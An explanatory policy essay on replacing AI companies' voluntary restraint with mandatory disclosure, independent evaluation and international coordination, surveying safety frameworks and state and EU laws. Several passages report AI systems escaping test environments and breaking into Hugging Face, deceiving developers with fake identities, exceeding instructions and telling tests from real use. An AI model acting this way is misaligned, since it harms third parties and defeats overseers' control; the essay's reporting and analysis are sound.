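# Mandatory disclosure, independent capability evaluation and international coordination as alternatives to voluntary restraint by AI companies

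## What would have to replace voluntary restraint?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and code, answer expert questions in science, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, most of them in the United States and China. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a leading Chinese developer is DeepSeek.

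Until recently, AI companies decided almost entirely for themselves which dangers to test for, what to tell outsiders, and whether to delay or withhold a model that worried them. Voluntary restraint is a company's decision to hold back when no law requires it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require some of them by law. Proposals to go further combine mandatory disclosure, shared testing standards, enforcement, and international coordination.

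### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

The frontier is hard to define because it keeps moving. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually go by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early suggestion of 10^26 FLOP, which was perhaps more than any developer had used at the time. It defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them. A rule that covered only models already shown to be dangerous would apply too late to require the tests that might reveal the danger.

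A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for sharing warnings about them, took its definition from a 2023 US executive order. The order listed three main kinds: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

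The most direct evidence now concerns hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated computer network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results measure what the models can do and are only weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

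The evidence is less direct in biology. During 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, although nobody had shown that a novice could build one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but smaller failures of control have happened since. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes a cyber test in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. This was far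 from full loss of control, because the institute could and did pause its riskiest tests, but it was one of several such incidents across the sector in 2026.

### The four links

The most prominent act of voluntary restraint so far shows what a rule would have to add. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model public. According to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company was concerned because AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute tested the model and found it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

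Nothing obliged its competitors to do the same. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the decision responsible "yet ultimately voluntary" and saw little that would reliably compel the next developer to follow it. Less than eight months after the announcement, the two OpenAI models had solved the institute's harder network. In October the White House and some of the leading companies had published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a positive step in many ways. But it too is voluntary, so a company can withdraw from it, whatever the companies' record of keeping such promises.

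A regime that did not depend on companies' goodwill would have to establish what a model can do, allow independent checks of that finding, attach consequences to it, and hold domestic and foreign competitors to the same rule.

**Learning what a model can do** is hard because abilities emerge during training, sometimes abruptly, instead of being programmed one by one. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. Anderljung and colleagues cite the discovery that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. Requiring developers to disclose what they tested for and what they found gives them a reason to run the tests and gives people outside the company access to the results. Without disclosure, a government may first learn of a capability from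 an attack that uses it.

**Independent checking** matters because the company that tests a model also loses money if the tests delay it. Without outside checks, the public cannot tell whether the results a company reports are right. Evaluation standards make such checks possible by specifying what a test for a given danger must include, which tools the model gets, and how much effort testers must put into bringing out its best performance (elicitation). Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Training costs too much for outsiders to build their own copy of the model, and published reports seldom give them enough information. Brundage and colleagues observe that these reports rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. There is some evidence that outside testing changes outcomes. Before several releases, the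 AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Enforcement supplies **a consequence**, which can be a fine for failing to report, an order to restrict or withdraw a model, or a licence that a developer needs before release. Britain's AI Security Institute is as good a public tester as any country has, but it is not a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when its safety assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Under this arrangement, the state can correctly conclude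 that a model is dangerous and still have to ask the company to act.

**The same rule for rivals** is needed because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. A national law can remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but it does much less about companies abroad. Most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside the reach of British law, and a firm that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap holds, a country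 acting alone to keep a dangerous closed model off the market gains perhaps half a year of safety.

International coordination is meant to close this gap, and demand for it has grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. But coordination limits what each country can decide for itself, leaves less room to try different rules, and can take years to negotiate with governments that want different things.

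Most of this chain was already in *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. The paper, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, ways to give regulators visibility into what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. It described self-regulation as a useful start but unlikely to be enough. It also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and considered licensing excessive for 2023 models. It focused mainly on the United States, so it left the problem of rivals abroad largely open.

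Their worry about acting too soon still shapes policy. Regulators who move early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. California chose to start with information, and New York and Illinois have since drawn on its approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. The approach mainly gathers and checks evidence, in the hope of learning which consequences are worth imposing. Starting this way is reasonable if the evidence arrives before serious harm occurs.

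### Who does what

Developers know the most about their models, including those they use internally but have not released. Government testing institutes, such as the two in Britain and the United States, usually examine models by agreement with the developer. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, both non-profits when they became known, run their own tests or review the developer's, on terms they negotiate with each company. Regulators have the legal power to demand information and punish companies that break the rules.

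In public debate, people often confuse the different kinds of work these actors do. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Disclosure means passing information, including test results, to someone outside the company. An audit is an outside examination of whether the company complies with the law or with its own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond.

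The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a virology protocol uplift trial, which tests how much the model's help improves people's performance. Running the trial was evaluation, and publishing the result was disclosure. An auditor would check whether the trial ran as the card describes, whether it tested the same version of the model that the company went on to use, whether anyone left out an unwelcome result, and whether managers then took the steps that their framework promised.

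A company can do any one of these well and the others badly. It can run excellent tests and publish nothing, or publish a long report on badly chosen tests. It can also pass an audit with a dangerous model if the rules it follows are weak enough, so Brundage and colleagues want meaningful safety standards in place for auditors to apply. They also argue that publication alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, but their point about confidential details doesn't depend on who makes it.

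### Disclosure to whom?

Some information may need to stay confidential, so disclosure rules have to specify who receives it. Publication helps customers decide whether to rely on a model, researchers look for errors, and journalists compare what a company promised with what it did. But attackers can also read what is published. A precise account of how a model could help make a pathogen would be useful to someone trying to make one, and companies already withhold details of this kind.

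A regulator can receive such details in confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders get a summarised or redacted audit report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, see the full report. Holding this information makes a regulator a target for theft, so Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators collect only what they clearly need and share it with few people. The public also cannot easily judge whether a regulator acted on a confidential warning.

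Neither route necessarily reaches the people who must defend against the danger, such as software maintainers, hospitals, power companies and the firms that make DNA to order. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a way to warn them, modeled on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the software's maker privately before publishing. Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the news became public. After a report of a new hacking ability, for instance, they could search for weak points in critical infrastructure, partly by using the same model.

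When Anthropic announced Mythos, it addressed all these audiences by publishing the system card, briefing officials in the United States and Britain, and setting up Project Glasswing, an industry initiative for defenders. Governments can also warn defenders themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did so in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), where it told organisations of every kind that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks they face. Such warnings are most useful in the months before an open-weight model reaches the same capability.

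## How well has voluntary restraint held?

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: making products safe before release, securing models and systems, and earning public trust. Among other things, the companies promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share what they learned with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights (the parameters needed to run a copy of a model) from theft. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than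 the best available at the time, and did not provide for inspections or penalties.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

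Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies turned the idea into a common pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. This is the strongest promise the industry has made collectively. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had since published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found no published framework from one signatory, China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and no full framework from another, France's Mistral.

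### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

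Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

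Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional and mostly concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match their precautions or delay until it can. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at about the same cost as the rival or less, but it would not necessarily delay a model to do this.

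These conditions leave out the most important case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In exchange, the new policy calls for more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an internal oversight trust must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

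OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

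There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, but every company can use it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm and lose it customers. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively, since each company can cite the others' lower bar. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because a safeguard can be better than the worst on the market and still be poor. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, so by mid-2026 four of the largest American developers had moved in the same direction.

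### What the compliance studies measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security might have scored zero because it disclosed nothing about it. Still, these promises are of limited use if the public cannot check whether companies are keeping them.

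Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. The scores, which predate Anthropic's rewrite, cover written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its document.

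Outsiders mostly learn of breaches of a framework from the company itself. Anthropic's public record of its policy's history includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some others, so those tests may have understated what the model could do. It judged the risk minimal, said it would track such gaps, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The disclosure is unusually candid, and the change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic itself judged how serious its breach was and rewrote the rule.

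The trend in openness is also poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it is weak evidence that any particular company became more secretive. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle, and the index suggests that such companies want to avoid embarrassment but gain little from being very open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it.

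The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader and more subjective. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and chose their own weights. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade was a B+ for sharing information, but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, and several of its graders are prominent critics of the industry, so a different panel might have graded more leniently. The retreat from pause pledges, however, can be seen in the companies' own documents without relying on these grades.

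### When companies did hold back

Companies that make weak promises can still act carefully, and in 2026 two of them gave up real business for safety reasons. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover two grades of chemical and biological weapons work, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. The company therefore seems to have acted on its own judgement, outside its written rules. The decision reflects well on that judgement but, as ARI objected, does not bind the next developer. However, the US government showed in June, with an export-control order against Anthropic, that it could force a withdrawal.

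A written threshold did lead OpenAI to slow development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities, and sets two levels of danger for each, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework then required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to sell. It also put its largest planned run on hold and began automated monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing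 power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to act, because other OpenAI models had escaped their test environment during internal tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but the two causes are hard to separate. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and set out the stronger safeguards it would need. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had spent time and money following the framework, but the framework did not keep the model off the market. Such a framework is supposed to allow a release if the safeguards are good enough, though in this case OpenAI judged the safeguards on its own product.

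Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. The decision came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less plausible that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

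OpenAI's threshold for withholding a model is harder to identify. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and had invented fake identities to deceive software developers. Outsiders could not check how it differed from the model OpenAI withheld. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold that model, since a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Restraint is harder when a model serves its customers well but endangers other people. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it, since Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are trying to catch up and have every incentive to release anyway. OpenAI also did not bind itself for long. It planned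 to build later versions on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models that solved the institute's harder hacking test.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why well-meaning companies may still release models too early. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that needs more safety work, and each can hold it back or release it now. Higher numbers are better for the company.

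| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore gains 1 by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because a company that fully trusts its rival to wait still does better by releasing.

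A fine can remove the temptation to release too early, but only if the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught exceeds the gain from early release. If the authorities catch one breach in ten, for example, the fine must be more than ten times the gain. Releasing first could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which would not outweigh a gain of that size even if every violation were caught.

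The penalty must also apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, A waits while B releases, and A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get with no rule. This is the position Anthropic fears when it refuses to commit alone.

Restraint is somewhat easier to sustain if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but releases in every later round once the other has cheated. Cheating then gains a company 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each must be able to see what the other did, which is hard when the dangerous step is using a model internally. The arrangement also fails if one company expects a lead so large that later rounds won't matter to it.

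The companies may, however, be in a different game, where the two highest payoffs are swapped so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each and releasing alone only 3. This could be because executives fear a disaster more than they value a temporary lead. A company would then release only out of fear that its rival will, and holding back is the better choice whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each company needs good evidence about the other, which disclosure and independent evaluation can supply, and no fine is necessary.

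Anthropic's conditional commitments fit the more hopeful assurance game, since the company promises to match rivals once it has strong evidence of their precautions. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined a call in September 2026 for slower development and stronger safety measures. Such statements are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to slow down. Companies' incentives probably differ. A leader with a reputation to protect may need only assurance, while a trailing company may gain a great deal from releasing alone. A regime designed for assurance would fail against even one such company, so it makes sense to keep penalties in reserve.

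### May rivals agree to hold back?

Companies could agree to restrain development together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing development through government measures and collective action among the leading developers, and in November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to capability. Competition law is an obstacle, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and an agreement to delay a product looks much like an agreement to limit supply.

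An agreement among AI companies to withhold dangerous models could violate American antitrust law, even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry may not exempt itself because it thinks competition is unsafe. An agreement to withhold models might fare better, since it would aim to set a safety standard rather than raise prices, but the companies would still risk penalties that can include treble damages.

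Without a pact, each company can still decide alone to hold back, publish its policy and hope that others copy it. Companies can usually share information about dangers and develop common tests if they keep prices and commercial plans out of the discussion. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, and American courts protect such lobbying as political petitioning. Governments can also approve an agreement themselves. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they joined agreements that the government had sponsored for national defence.

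The legal obstacle also protects the public. If a few leading companies agreed on who may release what, and when, they could shut out newcomers and keep prices high in the name of safety. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the companies were delaying a release out of prudence or to limit competition. If a public authority sets the limit after open debate, the companies get the common rule they say they want without the public having to trust them to write it.

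### What voluntary action does well

Voluntary action is fast. OpenAI changed its training practices within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, a period in which a legislature would have done little more than schedule a hearing. Voluntary action also lets companies correct mistakes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the company's own specialists cannot settle on a definition, one written into law in 2023 would probably have been bad. But frequent revision makes it easier for companies to weaken their commitments unnoticed, so Stelling and colleagues want them to publish each change with its justification.

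Companies also have relevant expertise, since they see their models first and have invented many of the practices that outsiders now recommend. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best practice found at any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies have therefore already found workable answers to many of the problems, but they have been slow to adopt one another's voluntarily. A legal minimum could spread good practices that already exist.

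Lawmakers have begun to turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Lawmakers would have had little to copy without several years of voluntary trial, but they also copied the frameworks' weaknesses. When a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one, and Stelling and colleagues found that the law remains unclear about what would count as a violation.

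## What must AI companies disclose by law today, and which companies are covered?

Since January 2026, California has required companies that train the largest AI models to publish information about them, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on such companies since August 2025. The US Congress is considering bills but has passed no equivalent law. The three state laws share most of their wording and rely heavily on publication, while the EU requires companies to give most of the important information to a regulator.

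### California's two tiers

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and so could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. A group of experts he convened then recommended an approach based on transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which keeps the computation threshold but has no shutdown or release rule.

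California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers every "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Large" frontier developers, which have more duties, are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Accounts of the law differ on whether it covers only these large developers.

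A smaller frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the company's website and a way to contact the company. Most product pages already contain this information. The company must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine a smaller one under this law for failing to report an incident, though an employee who suffered retaliation could sue the company.

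A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, as Stelling and colleagues had wanted. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum for any of this, so a company could comply with very high thresholds and no outside evaluators, as long as it disclosed both.

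"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

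The definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois copied, is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Theft of model weights counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model. An incident that harms nobody counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, the incident would probably fall outside the definition unless the agent had also deceived its developer or caused enormous damage.

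California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and summaries of any assessments large developers make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain either through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the original combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million minimum for training costs, but the final version adopted California's definition instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of its text.

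New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in several respects. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. Large developers must also file an ownership statement, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring further reports. That power could be the most important difference, because the office could respond to new dangers without waiting for the legislature.

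The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Summaries of the law disagree about its deadline for reporting incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California and New York have the same 24-hour rule.

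Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers, and it requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. The requirements for incident reporting, transparency reports and an annual ownership statement begin in January 2027. The framework and audit requirements begin a year later. A large developer that files no ownership statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and New York has the same rule. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, except that the state cannot withhold permission because a model is unsafe.

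Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for state regulation. A company operating nationally can write one framework for all three if the framework is as detailed as New York requires and the company undergoes the audit Illinois requires.

### The European rules and what changed in 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. They must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control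 and threats to fundamental rights among the risks these providers must address. Unlike the AI Act, the American laws mostly require companies only to describe their safety work.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The act has no revenue test.

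Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Companies that don't sign have to show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a detailed report on its risks. They publish summaries of these only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may know much more about a model than the public does.

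Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as a reason for amending the act. The amendment led to some reports that the EU had delayed the act, but the duties on general-purpose models still apply. They began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

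The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems built on general-purpose models, including the power to impose periodic penalty payments while a breach continues, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

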